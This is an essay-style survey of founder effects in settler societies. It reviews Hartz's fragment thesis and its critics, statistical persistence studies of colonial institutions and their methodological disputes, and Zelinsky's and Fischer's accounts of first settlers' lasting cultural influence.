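Historians who studied what the American revolutionaries had read posed the first major challenge to Hartz's account of the United States. Bernard Bailyn argued in 1967 that the revolutionaries drew on many sources and dreaded that liberty would decline into tyranny, as it had in ancient Rome. In 1975, J. G. A. Pocock traced this fear to a republican tradition that went back to Machiavelli and valued civic virtue above private gain. Within a generation, Hartz's account had fallen out of favour.

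Hartz's defenders reply that he used "Locke" to mean a general outlook that people could share without having read Locke's books. Meynell also points out that the 1964 book discusses republican virtue and connects it to property ownership, so Hartz already knew about the republican evidence. The historian Joyce Appleby likewise found that the founders agreed on Locke's central assumptions despite their other differences.

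The problem with this reply is that if "Locke" need not match what Locke wrote and can absorb republican virtue as well, almost any American founder counts as Lockean. But the republican reading does less damage to the wider theory than its popularity suggests. The fear of corrupt government that Bailyn and Pocock described also came from Britain, where it was common mainly among critics of the government. Settlers who carried it across the Atlantic and built a nation around it would still be a fragment, though with different beliefs.

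### Race and multiple traditions

Rogers Smith's objection is more serious, because he denied that there was a single founding outlook. In *Beyond Tocqueville, Myrdal, and Hartz* (1993), he argued that American politics had always contained several traditions, including liberalism, republicanism and a third that ranked people by race, sex and ancestry and had its own laws and intellectual defenders. On this view, slavery and racial limits on citizenship were as much part of the founding as the Declaration of Independence, and the outcome of each political struggle was open.

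Hartz did write about race, but he treated it as a consequence of the founders' ideology. Feudal settlers in Latin America could place conquered and enslaved people at the bottom of an existing hierarchy. Liberal settlers had no such hierarchy and believed that all people were equal, so slaveholders among them had either to free the enslaved or to deny that they were fully human. This explains why an egalitarian society might produce an especially harsh racial doctrine, but it explains less well why Americans kept excluding people on grounds of sex and national origin, or why segregation lasted for generations after the law had recognised former slaves as citizens.

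His treatment of Native Americans was weaker still. In a passage quoted by Boland, Hartz contrasted the destruction of "forests and Indian tribes" with social revolution, and held that this destruction was "wholly external" and could be completed. Boland argues that Hartz's theory depends on this claim. If the liberal outlook arrived whole and spread unopposed, then neither native peoples nor dispossessing them could have shaped it. In fact, native peoples were rivals to the settlers from the first day, but Hartz listed only European ideologies.

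### The historians' objections

Kloppenberg (*In Retrospect*, 2001) judged Hartz's 1955 book "too flat and too static" to serve as history. Hartz reduced Americans to seekers of property, although many of them cared at least as much about salvation. He also treated their deepest conflicts as confusion among people who really agreed. The society he called "liberal" regulated its economy heavily before the Civil War, and courts justified the rules by appeal to the people's welfare. Later reformers won a graduated income tax and permanent regulation of business, and in 1944 Roosevelt campaigned for rights to a job, housing and medical care. The Civil War is the hardest conflict to reconcile with Hartz's thesis, since it killed at least 600,000 soldiers in a country that supposedly agreed on fundamentals.

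Hartz answered earlier critics by arguing that domestic quarrels look small when compared with those abroad. American parties argued about banks and tariffs while Europeans fought over whether kings, churches or private property should exist. In 1974 he repeated that the Mayflower had left behind "the experiences of class, revolution, and collectivism" from which European socialism came. This is a fair defence of the method, but Hartz never said how large a conflict would have to be to count against him. His theory is very hard to refute because even a civil war can be classified as a quarrel among liberals.

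Leonard Krieger, an early reviewer, objected that Hartz had compared one country with a whole continent. He argued that liberty and democracy mattered less the farther east one went in Europe, so a comparison among nations would have found differences within Europe as large as those between Europe and America.

Kloppenberg adds that socialism was the wrong test. By the time Hartz wrote, social democrats in northern Europe had settled for mixed economies and welfare states. Germany's Social Democrats dropped Marxism from their programme in 1959. The left of the Democratic Party was much closer to these parties than to nineteenth-century revolutionaries. If so, much of the difference Hartz set out to explain was temporary, and the rise of revolutionary socialism in Europe may be the exception that needs explaining.

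Australian scholars received the thesis politely. The *Australian Economic History Review* devoted an issue to it in 1973, and Miriam Dixson used it in 1976 to explain relations between men and women in early New South Wales. But the historian John Hirst, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Louis Hartz*, concluded that the thesis "did not win assent or committed followers".

The timing of Australian settlement is one reason to doubt Hartz's thesis. Britain founded New South Wales as a convict colony in 1788. The Chartists, whose campaign for working men's votes Hartz saw as a source of Australian radicalism, did not appear until 1838. Australia's population then rose during the gold rushes, from about 440,000 in 1851 to nearly 1.2 million in 1861. If Chartist ideas set the country's course, they came with migrants who arrived decades after the first settlers. Horowitz's account of Canada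 also relies on later arrivals. Both accounts treat as influential whichever group arrived before the society's outlook became fixed, but nobody has an independent way to date when that happened.

Australia also had would-be aristocrats. In 1853 the politician William Wentworth proposed a hereditary nobility for New South Wales, and opponents ridiculed it as a "bunyip aristocracy", after a creature of Aboriginal legend. The proposal is evidence against a purely radical founding, but Hartz allowed for such "imperfections" in every fragment and would have predicted its failure.

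### What surveys can show

Surveys may offer a cleaner test, at least of whether Canadians and Americans differ as the theory implies. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset thought they did, and traced the difference to 1776, when Americans rejected the Crown and the colonies to their north stayed loyal. He argued that Americans became more individualist and suspicious of government, while Canadians became more deferential and more willing to use the state.

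Edward Grabb and James Curtis compared regions as well as nations in *Regions Apart* (2005). They found that English Canadians and northern Americans were similar on many questions. The larger differences were between Quebec, usually the most liberal of the four regions they studied, and the American South, usually the most conservative. This counts against the theory that the Loyalists' departure set English Canada on a separate path. It also makes national averages misleading, since the South makes the American average more conservative and Quebec makes the Canadian average more liberal.

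Within the United States, a 1990 article by Jack Citrin, Beth Reingold and Donald Green found that people linked being American with liberty, equality of opportunity and individual achievement. Meynell counts this as support for Hartz. But the article also found an ethnic and exclusionary side to American identity, as Smith's theory of multiple traditions would predict. No survey from the late twentieth century can show where its respondents' beliefs came from, because schools, wars and decades of prosperity could have produced the same answers.

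### How the predictions fared

Abbott (2005), in *Still Louis Hartz after All These Years*, defends the thesis by interpreting the 1960s in Hartz's terms. He notes that critics rely almost entirely on the early United States, and argues that Hartz's concepts still give the best account of recent American politics. His interpretation answers those who call the concepts obsolete, but it is weak evidence that they give the best account, because the same decade can also be interpreted plausibly using Smith's concepts.

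The theory's clearest testable claim is that a liberal fragment would never develop a large socialist party. In the United States this held throughout the twentieth century. Eugene Debs, the most successful Socialist candidate for president, won 6% of the vote in 1912. More recently, voters have become somewhat less averse to the word "socialist". Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, won about 43% of the vote in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and Zohran Mamdani, who also uses the label, was elected mayor of New York in 2025. Both ran as Democrats, on programmes closer to a European welfare state than to public ownership of industry. Still, voters in a country with no feudal past evidently can support people who call themselves socialists.

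The theory also implies that socialism should be weakest in the United States, stronger in English Canada and stronger again in Europe. This ranking is correct, but Hartz and Horowitz knew it before they proposed their explanation. Party systems, access to land and early voting rights for white men could also explain much of the ranking. There are too few settler societies to separate the effects of these causes.

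The thesis also implies that Americans should keep their faith in self-made success even when such success becomes rarer, because that faith is part of their national identity. The evidence is mixed. Among sons of fathers in the bottom quarter by education, income and occupation, 23% had reached the top quarter in 1973, but only 10% had done so 25 years later. Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center in 2002 were still more hopeful about their own economic prospects than people in most other countries, but half expected the nation's children to be worse off than their elders.

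Hartz's thesis is worse at explaining what Americans fight about. Since the 1970s Americans have divided sharply over religion, abortion and marriage, which a theory of economic classes gives little reason to expect. A uniquely American tradition also cannot explain why the country cut back parts of its welfare state, since Britain was doing the same at the time.

Hartz's thesis predicts that a founding outlook should weaken once isolation ends. This prediction best separates the thesis from a general belief that traditions are stubborn. McCarthyism can't be used to test the prediction because it helped inspire the theory. Quebec after 1960 and the end of apartheid in South Africa are better tests, since most of those events came after Hartz had published.

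## Statistical evidence that colonial institutions last

Hartz studied too few settler societies to test his thesis. Since about 2000, economists have tried to solve this by comparing dozens of former colonies, or hundreds of districts within one country. They mostly study property rights, forced labour and schools, which are easier to measure than a political outlook, and ask whether places that differed under colonial rule still differ today.

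### How a persistence study works

A persistence study links a historical exposure to a modern outcome. The exposure might be the number of people slave traders took from a region, and the outcome how much its inhabitants trust their neighbours now. In the simplest version, the researcher fits a straight line:

y = α + βx + ε

Here x is a place's exposure, y is its outcome and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. The slope β measures the effect of x only if x is unrelated to everything in ε, which is rarely true. For example, if a colonial government built railways to towns with good harbours, those towns might be richer today even without the railways.

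Researchers can't rerun history, so they look for natural experiments, in which chance determined which places were exposed to a colonial institution, almost as a lottery would. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Colonial Persistence*, describe several ways to do this. Some studies compare only close neighbours, which share most unmeasured influences. Others compare places on either side of a border between two colonial regimes. A third method uses an instrumental variable, something that changed the exposure and could affect the outcome only through that change.

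Between 1848 and 1856, Lord Dalhousie, the Governor-General of India, annexed several princely states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. The economist Lakshmi Iyer used these deaths as an instrument for direct British rule. A ruler's death without an heir in those years should affect a district's schools a century later only by bringing the district under British control. Iyer found that areas left to Indian princes later had better access to schools, health facilities and roads than areas under direct British rule.

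Statistics can show that an instrument changed the exposure, but can't prove that it didn't affect the outcome in some other way. Researchers have to defend that assumption, called the exclusion restriction, with historical argument.

### Settler mortality and property rights

In the most famous persistence study, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used settler death rates as their instrument to study why some former colonies are so much richer than others. They argued that where Europeans could live safely, they settled in large numbers and demanded the property rights and limits on government that they knew from home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed most newcomers, colonial powers sent few settlers and built states designed to extract wealth. Both kinds of state, they argued, outlasted colonial rule.

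Europeans knew that settlers died at high rates in some places. The Pilgrims chose North America over Guyana because of Guyana's death rates. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, and Britain sent them to Australia instead. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72% of its European settlers died.

To test the theory, Acemoglu and his co-authors collected death rates for European soldiers and sailors, and for bishops in Latin America, mostly from before 1850. They measured modern institutions with a score from 0 to 10 for how well a country protected investors' property from government seizure. The table divides the 64 former colonies they studied into four groups by death rate. The incomes are geometric means calculated from their reported averages.

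| Settler deaths per 1,000 a year | European share of population, 1900 | Protection score, 1985–95 | Income per person, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65.4 | 32% | 7.9 | $7,300 |
| 65.4 to 78.1 | 26% | 6.5 | $4,400 |
| 78.1 to 280 | 8% | 6.0 | $2,300 |
| 280 or more | 0.5% | 5.9 | $1,300 |

In this sample, doubling the death rate goes with a protection score 0.423 points lower and a natural logarithm of income 0.397 lower, which means about 33% less income. Dividing 0.397 by 0.423 gives the instrumental estimate: one extra point of protection raises log income by an estimated 0.94, which multiplies income by about 2.6. Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated that raising Nigeria's score from 5.6 to Chile's 7.8 could in the long run increase its income as much as sevenfold. Chile was over 11 times as rich as Nigeria. In an earlier version of the study, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000)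 attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

A simple comparison of scores and incomes, with no instrument, gives 0.52 instead of 0.94. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer the explanation that the score measures institutions poorly, which makes the simple estimate too small. But the gap could also arise because the instrumental estimate is too large, which would happen if disease made countries poor other than through institutions. The table gives some reason to suspect this, because the two groups with the highest death rates have almost the same protection score, yet income is about 40% lower in the deadlier one.

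Acemoglu and his co-authors reply that these diseases were far less dangerous to adults who had grown up with them. Local troops in Bengal and Madras died at annual rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, compared with 70 to 170 for British troops in the same places. These figures are good evidence about soldiers, but malaria mainly kills young children, and a disease can hold back an economy without killing adults.

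Settlers also brought schooling and skills. Fenske and colleagues cite several researchers who think these, rather than institutions, explain why settler colonies grew rich. This objection matters a lot for economic policy but less for founder effects, since the settlers made the lasting difference on either account.

Founders are only part of the theory, however. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that conditions in a colony mattered more than which European country had colonised it. A colony's first institutions also did not always last. In early Australia, former jailers owned most of the land, and the law gave others little protection against them. The settlers, most of them former convicts, demanded jury trials and elections. Britain resisted before giving way, and the institutions the settlers won were the ones that survived.

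### The dispute over the death rates

The economist David Albouy criticised the study's data rather than its theory in a working paper also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. He objected that the study used death rates from other countries for 36 of its 64 countries. He also argued that it mixed the death rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers (many of them on campaign) in a way that favoured its hypothesis.

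Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, summarise the version Albouy published in 2012. In one of his examples, the original study appeared to have applied a death rate from western Mali to six other countries, some as distant as Angola and Uganda. Rates among those countries' neighbours ranged from 78 to 2,004 per 1,000. (Rates can exceed 1,000 because they are calculated as if each soldier who died was replaced.) When Albouy dropped the 36 countries and allowed for rates that came from campaigns and labourers, the link between death rates and property rights lost statistical significance in most versions. The instrument is useless without that link, because the method then divides by a number that could be close to zero.

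Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), accepting that a single epidemic could have produced some of the highest mortality rates. They capped all rates at 250 per 1,000, a maximum suggested by a nineteenth-century authority on military deaths, which strengthened their results. With the cap, the results held even among the 28 countries Albouy had kept. They also traced much of his result to Gambia, which had an extreme death rate but a surprisingly good score for its institutions. They justified the borrowed rates with medical and life-insurance records showing what Europeans knew about those countries.

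The cap is reasonable, because settlers who expected a quarter of a garrison to die each year would hardly have been more deterred by a higher rate. But if the result depends on one country out of 28, the evidence is fragile whichever side is right about that country.

To find out whether economists had settled the dispute, Buchner and colleagues invited 3,022 researchers, most of whom had cited one of the papers involved, and recruited others through two professional networks. In spring 2024, 352 people took part, before Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics that October. After reading short summaries of the three papers, 51% leaned towards Albouy, 38% leaned towards the original authors and 11% were neutral. Respondents agreed strongly that institutions matter for development, but agreed much less strongly that the original study had shown it.

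Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the survey is good evidence against treating the original result either as settled or as refuted by Albouy.

### The boundary of Peru's mita

A comparison within one country avoids many of these problems. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a forced-labour system that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. The mita required over 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities just outside the mita's boundary sent nobody.

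Much of the mita boundary follows a steep drop in the Andes, where altitude and ethnic make-up change abruptly, so Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru where both were similar on both sides. Tax and population records from just before 1573 also showed no difference there. If nothing else changes suddenly at the boundary, a sudden change in living standards today is probably due to the mita.

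Dell estimated that the mita, nearly two centuries after it ended, still lowers household consumption in the affected districts by about 25% and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points. The stunting estimate is more secure because it comes from a height census of schoolchildren that covers about four times as many districts as the household survey used to estimate consumption.

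She then examined why the effect had lasted. Spain had discouraged large private estates in mita districts because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers, and had promoted communal landholding instead. After independence, the Peruvian government abolished communal tenure without giving peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed. Outside the mita districts, estate owners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. Peru broke up the estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads to reach markets.

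The design compares districts within the same empire, so it can't show what Spanish rule as a whole did to Peru. A conquering state also imposed the mita on people already living there, whereas the founders of a settler society make rules for themselves. The mita therefore shows that early rules can have very long effects, but not that founders' values do. Migration had eroded the mita's effects on population before independence, according to a 2025 study by Abad and Maurer that Fenske and colleagues cite.

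### Spatial noise

Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in climate, religion, income and much else. Two unrelated variables can therefore correlate by chance, for example because both happen to be higher in the north than in the south. Ordinary significance tests treat each place as independent evidence, so they greatly underestimate how often this happens.

The economist Morgan Kelly made this criticism in papers from 2019 and 2020. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly 2024, published in a journal in 2025) developed it further using spatial noise, meaning random numbers that tend to be similar in nearby places. In one simulation, Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two unrelated noise values, one labelled history and one labelled a modern outcome. A common measure of evidence is the t-statistic, an estimate divided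 by its margin of uncertainty. When the data are unrelated, it should be above about 2 or below about -2 only 5% of the time. In these simulations its size, ignoring sign, was larger than 2 in 38% of cases and larger than 4 in 8%. Nearby towns had such similar values that all 250 gave about as much information about the average as 12 independent towns would have.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals. When they replaced the historical exposure with noise, the median study's method produced a "significant" effect 27% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Simple controls for location made 10 of the 30 results insignificant. After a fuller correction, only two remained significant at the 5% level. One linked the Spanish Inquisition to incomes today and the other linked folk tales to trust, so neither was about colonial institutions.

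Results from both studies described above lost statistical significance when Conley and Kelly retested them. In the settler-mortality study, the estimated link between death rates and property rights fell by more than half. From Dell's study, they tested the result for household consumption but not the better-supported result for stunting.

These tests don't rule out the effects, and Conley and Kelly insist they aren't trying to disprove any individual study. Their fuller correction usually divides the map into about four large regions and requires a t-statistic of roughly 3.2 for significance, so it can easily miss a real effect. Controls for location can also remove part of what a researcher wants to measure. Tropical diseases follow geography, for example, so comparing only countries in similar locations discards much of the variation in settlers' death rates.

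Conley and Kelly also divided the data from 27 of the studies into regions. In 18 of those studies, at least one region had an effect in the opposite direction to the overall result. Some reversals are likely by chance in small samples, and this comparison left out most of the original control variables. But if an effect is positive in one part of a country and negative in another, the overall average is a poor guide to the effect in a new settlement.

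Fenske and colleagues point out that the problem affects any research that uses data from maps, and that several corrections for it now exist. Future studies can use them from the start. It is fair to conclude that most older studies overstated how certain their results were.

### How large the effects are

In *Persistence*, a critical review of seven papers, Jaime Sevilla tried to estimate how strong such effects usually are. The papers' subjects included the African slave trade, medieval Italian city-states and the ancestral use of the plough. To compare their results, he expressed each in standard deviations, a measure of how widely places differ.

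On average, a place one standard deviation higher on the historical exposure differed by about 0.28 standard deviations on the modern outcome. The figure was about 0.11 for estimates that used natural experiments to isolate cause and effect. An effect of 0.11 would move a place from the middle of the ranking to about the 54th percentile. In a regression with no other variables, it would account for about 1% of the variation between places, compared with about 8% for an effect of 0.28.

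Sevilla calls both averages naive. The causal figure rests almost entirely on two papers, which would carry about 99% of the weight if estimates were weighted by precision. One found that people whose ancestors suffered more from the slave trade trust others less. Kelly's 2020 paper found that this result depended on respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, although they make up a large part of the sample. The other estimate was Sevilla's own reanalysis, which linked medieval self-government in Italian cities to medals for resisting fascism. Journals also prefer striking results, so the typical effect of a historical event could be smaller than either average.

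Sevilla also considers whether an effect belongs to a place or to its people. Researchers can test this by studying children of immigrants, who live under the same government but whose parents came from different places. He found strong evidence of this kind in only one paper. Among children of immigrants in Europe, those whose parents came from countries with longer exposure to the medieval Western Church had more individualistic attitudes. He found moderate evidence in the slave-trade study, which compared people living in the same area whose ancestors came from different places. Settlers could evidently carry some attitudes to a new country and pass them on, although these comparisons can't separate upbringing from anything else children get from their parents.

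### Effects that fade, reverse or appear late

Sevilla saw no clear relation between the size of a historical effect and its age, but seven papers are too few to show whether such effects weaken over time. Fenske and colleagues review many more studies and find that some effects have lasted while others have disappeared. Living standards are still worse in former rubber concessions in the Congo, and education and incomes are still higher near old Jesuit missions in South America. In India, some differences left by colonial land taxes and indirect rule have shrunk since 1991, particularly where governments tried to equalise public services. In Cameroon, gaps in education between the former British and French zones have closed and reopened as governments changed their policies.

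Hartz treated French Canada as a feudal fragment. Its seigneurial system, under which farmers owed dues to a lord, had held down wages. Geloso, Kufenko and Arsenault-Morin found that this effect vanished within two decades of the system's abolition, partly because the farmers had never absorbed norms of servitude. This evidence concerns wages rather than political beliefs, but it suggests that people can live under a founding institution for generations without coming to believe in it.

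In the largest reversal, former colonies with denser populations in 1500 tended to be poorer countries in 1995. More Europeans settled where fewer people lived, and several of those places, such as Canada and Australia, became rich. Chanda, Cook and Putterman showed that the reversal disappears if researchers follow populations instead of places, since the descendants of people from societies that were advanced in 1500 still tend to be richer. This fits the idea that settlers bring something lasting with them, but it doesn't show whether the important thing was their institutions, their skills or the power to take other people's land.

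In a 2021 study, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn proposed one reason some customs last longer than others. Customs that suited people's grandparents probably still work if the climate has changed little since then, but following them is riskier if it has changed a lot. They found that people whose ancestors lived with a more stable climate attach more importance to tradition today. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Conley and Kelly's retest, which used data from 72 countries, gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the theory is right, settlers should be most willing to drop old customs when they first reach an unfamiliar place, and their descendants should hold on more firmly to whatever replaced them.

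### When an effect outlives its institution

Persistence can mean that an institution survives or that its effects do, and one often happens without the other. The table gives examples from Dell and from Fenske and colleagues.

| Arrangement | What happened to it | What happened to its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forced mine labour in Peru | Ended in 1812 | Affected districts were still poorer in 2001 |
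| Colonial railways in Ghana | Fell into disuse | Towns still cluster along the old lines |
| Seigneurial tenure in French Canada | Ended in the nineteenth century | The wage gap closed within two decades |
| British and French law in Shanghai | Gave way to Chinese civil law after 1926 | The gap in financial development eroded |
| Land that Native Americans on US reservations could not sell | Restrictions remain | The shortfall in land use grew from 4% in 1982 to 10% in 2012 |

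Institutions can survive because powerful people gain from them. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson suggest that new rulers who inherit an extractive state may prefer to use it rather than pay for a better one, especially if they are a small group who can keep most of the proceeds. Guatemala reintroduced forced labour after independence to provide workers for its coffee growers, and kept it until 1945. Where a colony has secure property rights, people who have invested under those rights have a reason to defend them.

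Casey and Klemp, cited by Fenske and colleagues, point out that studies using a historical instrument to measure the effect of a modern institution can also capture the effects of earlier institutions. If settlers' property rights encouraged people to build schools in 1900, and those schools still raise incomes, the settler-mortality method counts that benefit as an effect of property rights in the 1990s. Correcting for this can greatly reduce the estimated importance of modern institutions. The settlers would still have had a lasting influence, but it would not depend on their institutions surviving.

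Founders can affect the distant future without controlling it. Viceroy Francisco Toledo organised the mita to revive silver production. The silver ran out and the mita ended, but families in southern Peru may still be living with the mita's effects, which Toledo neither planned nor had any reason to want.

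## Why first settlers shape a region more than later arrivals

In most settler societies, later migrants outnumbered the founders many times over. The founders' ways could last only if those migrants adopted them, moved on or had too little influence to change them. In *The Cultural Geography of the United States* (1973), the geographer Wilbur Zelinsky argued that founders usually keep their influence, and called this the doctrine of first effective settlement.

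### Zelinsky's doctrine

The doctrine, as Saint-Andre quotes it in *The Anglosphere in America*, applies both to empty land and to land from which invaders have driven the earlier inhabitants. In either case, the traits of "the first group able to effect a viable, self-perpetuating society" are crucial to the area's later social and cultural geography, "no matter how tiny the initial band of settlers may have been". Zelinsky thought a few score colonists could matter more to a place's culture than tens of thousands of immigrants a few generations later.

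The settlement has to be viable, so Zelinsky excluded failed colonies such as Walter Raleigh's in what is now North Carolina. He compared the doctrine to the founder effect in biology, although he didn't think the founders differed from other Europeans by chance. Migrants to America were mostly young adults, a disproportionate number were men, and members of dissenting churches were heavily overrepresented. He also allowed for other influences on American culture, including the long journey, change within America and continuing contact with the rest of the world.

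It is hard to say in advance which settlement will count as effective. Swedish colonists founded New Sweden on the Delaware River in 1638, and the Dutch conquered it in 1655. *When Does a Settler Become an Ancient Settler?* describes how people who traced their ancestry to that colony later had to petition a Pennsylvania Assembly made up mostly of newcomers of British descent. The Swedish community was viable in the ordinary sense, having survived for over half a century, but it no longer made the laws. If we call the Quakers the first effective settlers only because their institutions prevailed, the doctrine becomes true by definition, so a fair test has to identify the first effective settlers before looking at which group prevailed.

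### Fischer's four British migrations

The best-known history along these lines is David Hackett Fischer's *Albion's Seed* (1989), which traces American regional cultures to four migrations from different parts of Britain and Ireland. The dates and places in the table come from Mancall (1992), in *The Multicultural Origins of British America*, and most of the legacies come from an interview with Fischer, American Heritage's *How British Are You?*

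| Migrants | Where they settled | What Fischer thinks they left |
|---|---|---|
| Puritans from eastern England, 1629–40 | Massachusetts | Devotion to learning, and liberty as the ordered freedom of a community |
| Royalist gentry and their servants from southern England, about 1642–75 | Virginia | Respect for rank and leisure, and liberty as the right to rule without interference |
| Quakers and others from the North Midlands and Wales, about 1675–1725 | Delaware Valley | The flat "midland" accent, and liberty as something people owe one another |
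| Borderers from northern Britain and northern Ireland, 1718–75 | Appalachian backcountry | Rough sports and double negatives, and liberty as a man's natural right to defend himself and his family |

The Puritan migration brought only about 21,000 people, but Fischer argues that they were enough to dominate the religion, politics and social life of the Northeast. He compared 24 kinds of custom, from building houses to raising children, and looked for matches between British and American regions. New Englanders spoke of "improving" time, while Virginians spoke of "killing" it. People in East Anglia and New England said that horses "neighed", while people in the English midlands and the Delaware Valley said that they "whinnied".

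Small matches like these are better evidence than a shared love of liberty, because American soil and climate would not lead people to prefer one word for a horse's noise over another. Fischer also argued that slavery could not have created Virginia's culture, because enslaved Africans did not arrive in large numbers until the colony was nearly a century old.

Some of Fischer's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that all but two of the first 40 presidents descended from at least one of the four migrations. But anyone has up to 256 ancestors eight generations back, so a person whose family had been in the country that long could easily have one from these groups, whatever culture they grew up in.

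Many historians objected to the book. Peter Clark thought its British source regions lacked coherence and that Fischer had picked his evidence to suit them. Jack Greene complained that Fischer paid too little attention to when and where his evidence came from, and that his "cultural determinism" hid how much immigrants had remade their cultures in America. Virginia DeJohn Anderson rejected the book's central metaphor, writing that "cultures are not seeds", and James Horn called parts of the account of Virginia "fiction". Even Edmund Morgan, who largely admired the book, worried that its thesis explained too much. In a 1991 review, Zelinsky faulted it for relying on a single cause.

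Alan Taylor raised the objection that matters most for founder effects, that Fischer had reduced each culture to that of its ruling elite. By Fischer's own estimate, indentured servants made up about 70% of Virginia's population, but he traced its culture to a small gentry. The gentry weren't the first settlers either. The English founded Jamestown in 1607, and Fischer dated Virginia's character to the gentry's arrival after 1640. If Fischer is right, controlling land and government mattered more than arriving first.

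Mancall contrasts Fischer's approach with a 1991 collection of essays that includes Native and African Americans among the people who shaped the colonies. In one essay, James Merrell quotes a Wicomiss man who told Maryland's governor in 1634 that the colonists were strangers and should conform to the customs of the country. Zelinsky expected later immigrants to conform in the same way. The English did not conform, because they soon had the numbers and weapons to refuse.

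### Why newcomers may not dilute the founders

Newcomers usually arrive as individuals or families in a place where other people already own the land and run the courts, schools and churches. A farmer who wants secure title must get it under the existing law, and a shopkeeper must learn the language customers speak. Their children grow up among classmates who follow local habits. Each family has good reasons to adapt and little power to change the rules, even if immigrants as a group are numerous.

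Newcomers can also move on from the region where they arrive. By the time the borderers reached Philadelphia, settlers had taken most of the coastal land and what remained was expensive. The Quakers disliked the borderers' ways and hurried them inland, so hundreds of thousands of migrants created a new region in the Appalachians without overwhelming the older one on the coast.

Modern evidence suggests that immigrants adopt local norms. In *Natives' Gender Norms and the Labor Market Integration of Female Immigrants*, Bredtmann and Otten (2025) found that immigrant women worked more in regions where native women's labour force participation was closer to men's. They found no similar pattern among immigrant men, and evidence that neither local economic conditions nor the women's choice of region explained the result. Local organisations can speed up this process. Between 1880 and 1940, American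 settlement houses offered immigrants services such as job training and childcare. In *Welcoming the Tired and Poor*, Coluccia (2025) found that these neighbourhood centres increased labour force participation and income.

A simple model shows how much assimilation matters. Suppose newcomers make up a share m of each generation, and a share a of them adopt the founders' ways. The rest keep the ways of the outside world, and children copy the people around them at random. After k generations, the fraction of the founders' original distinctiveness that remains is

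D = (1 − m × (1 − a))^k

If newcomers are 20% of each generation, the results are:

| Share of newcomers who assimilate | Left after 4 generations | Left after 8 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 66% | 43% |
| 90% | 92% | 85% |

With these numbers, founders keep half their distinctiveness for eight generations if about 59% of newcomers assimilate. Their share of the population's ancestry falls to 17% whatever the assimilation rate, assuming all families are the same size. The founders' culture can therefore survive even when most of the population's ancestry comes from newcomers. Fischer said that only 19% of Americans had British ancestry, but this alone does not refute his claim that most of them have inherited a British culture.

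The model's weakness is that it treats assimilation as fixed. Newcomers who arrive together in large numbers can open their own schools, marry one another and elect their own officials, so fewer of them need to assimilate. If they become the majority, pressure to conform favours their customs over the founders'. The doctrine is therefore more plausible where migration is steady and dispersed than where one organised group arrives all at once.

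### A test with new and divided counties

In *Settlers and Norms*, Haddad (2023) tested the doctrine on US counties created between 1840 and 1940. "New" counties were formed on land that had belonged to no county. "Partitioned" counties split off from existing ones, which already had settled communities and local institutions. If first settlers matter because they arrive before institutions have formed, their origins should predict later behaviour in new counties but not in partitioned ones.

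Haddad counted everyone recorded in the first available census after a county's creation as a settler. In new counties, 64% of these settlers came from other states, 15% came from abroad, and the rest were born in the same state. The census mostly left out Native Americans before 1900, so a "new" county was not necessarily empty.

No survey had asked these settlers what they believed about women's work, so Haddad used the share of women in the labour force in the countries they came from. For settlers from other states, she used whether women there had the right to own property and keep their earnings. She then compared counties within the same state, allowing for the decade they were created, climate, terrain and other local conditions.

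The origins of a new county's foreign-born settlers predicted what share of its women worked. The estimates imply that if all the foreign-born settlers came from countries where relatively many women worked, female participation soon after the county's creation would be about 7 percentage points higher than if none did. That is a large difference, since the average was only 11%. A century later, the difference would be about 2 points.

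Haddad found no such link in partitioned counties at either date. She also repeated the analysis for new counties using residents from 10, 20 and up to 80 years after the county was created. These residents' origins did not predict how many women worked, either at the time or later.

Attitudes followed the same pattern. In surveys from the 1990s, people were about 28% more likely to think that husbands and wives should both contribute to household income if they lived in new counties that had once drawn more settlers from countries where many women worked.

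Two checks support a cultural explanation. Settlers' origins did not predict how many men worked, so these counties did not simply have more jobs for everyone. Haddad's results also held when she accounted for how long each county had been on the frontier. *Frontier History and Gender Norms in the United States* (Bazzi, Brodeur and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer women work today in counties that spent longer on the frontier.

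Families in which women worked may also have chosen to settle where women could find work. To deal with this, Haddad used an instrument based on bad weather in Europe, which pushed people to emigrate regardless of conditions in Iowa. The results held, but the instrument also depends on each county's age when the census recorded its settlers, and that age could affect women's work in other ways.

The effect is also puzzlingly large. Because foreign-born settlers were only 15% of the population, foreign-born women would have needed a participation rate about 47 points higher to raise a whole county's rate by 7 points on their own. Either their neighbours copied them, as the doctrine implies, or their origins were a sign of something else about the county. The results based on women's property rights, which cover the much larger group of settlers from other states, changed a lot when Haddad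 controlled for the settlers' age, literacy and family structure.

The effect also faded quickly, from 0.07 to 0.02 over a century, or roughly four generations. That leaves about 29% of it, less than the 41% left in the model when nobody assimilates. However, the long-run estimate that used the weather instrument was more than twice as large, which would leave over half. The comparison is rough because real counties did not all receive 20% newcomers in each generation and women's work was changing everywhere.

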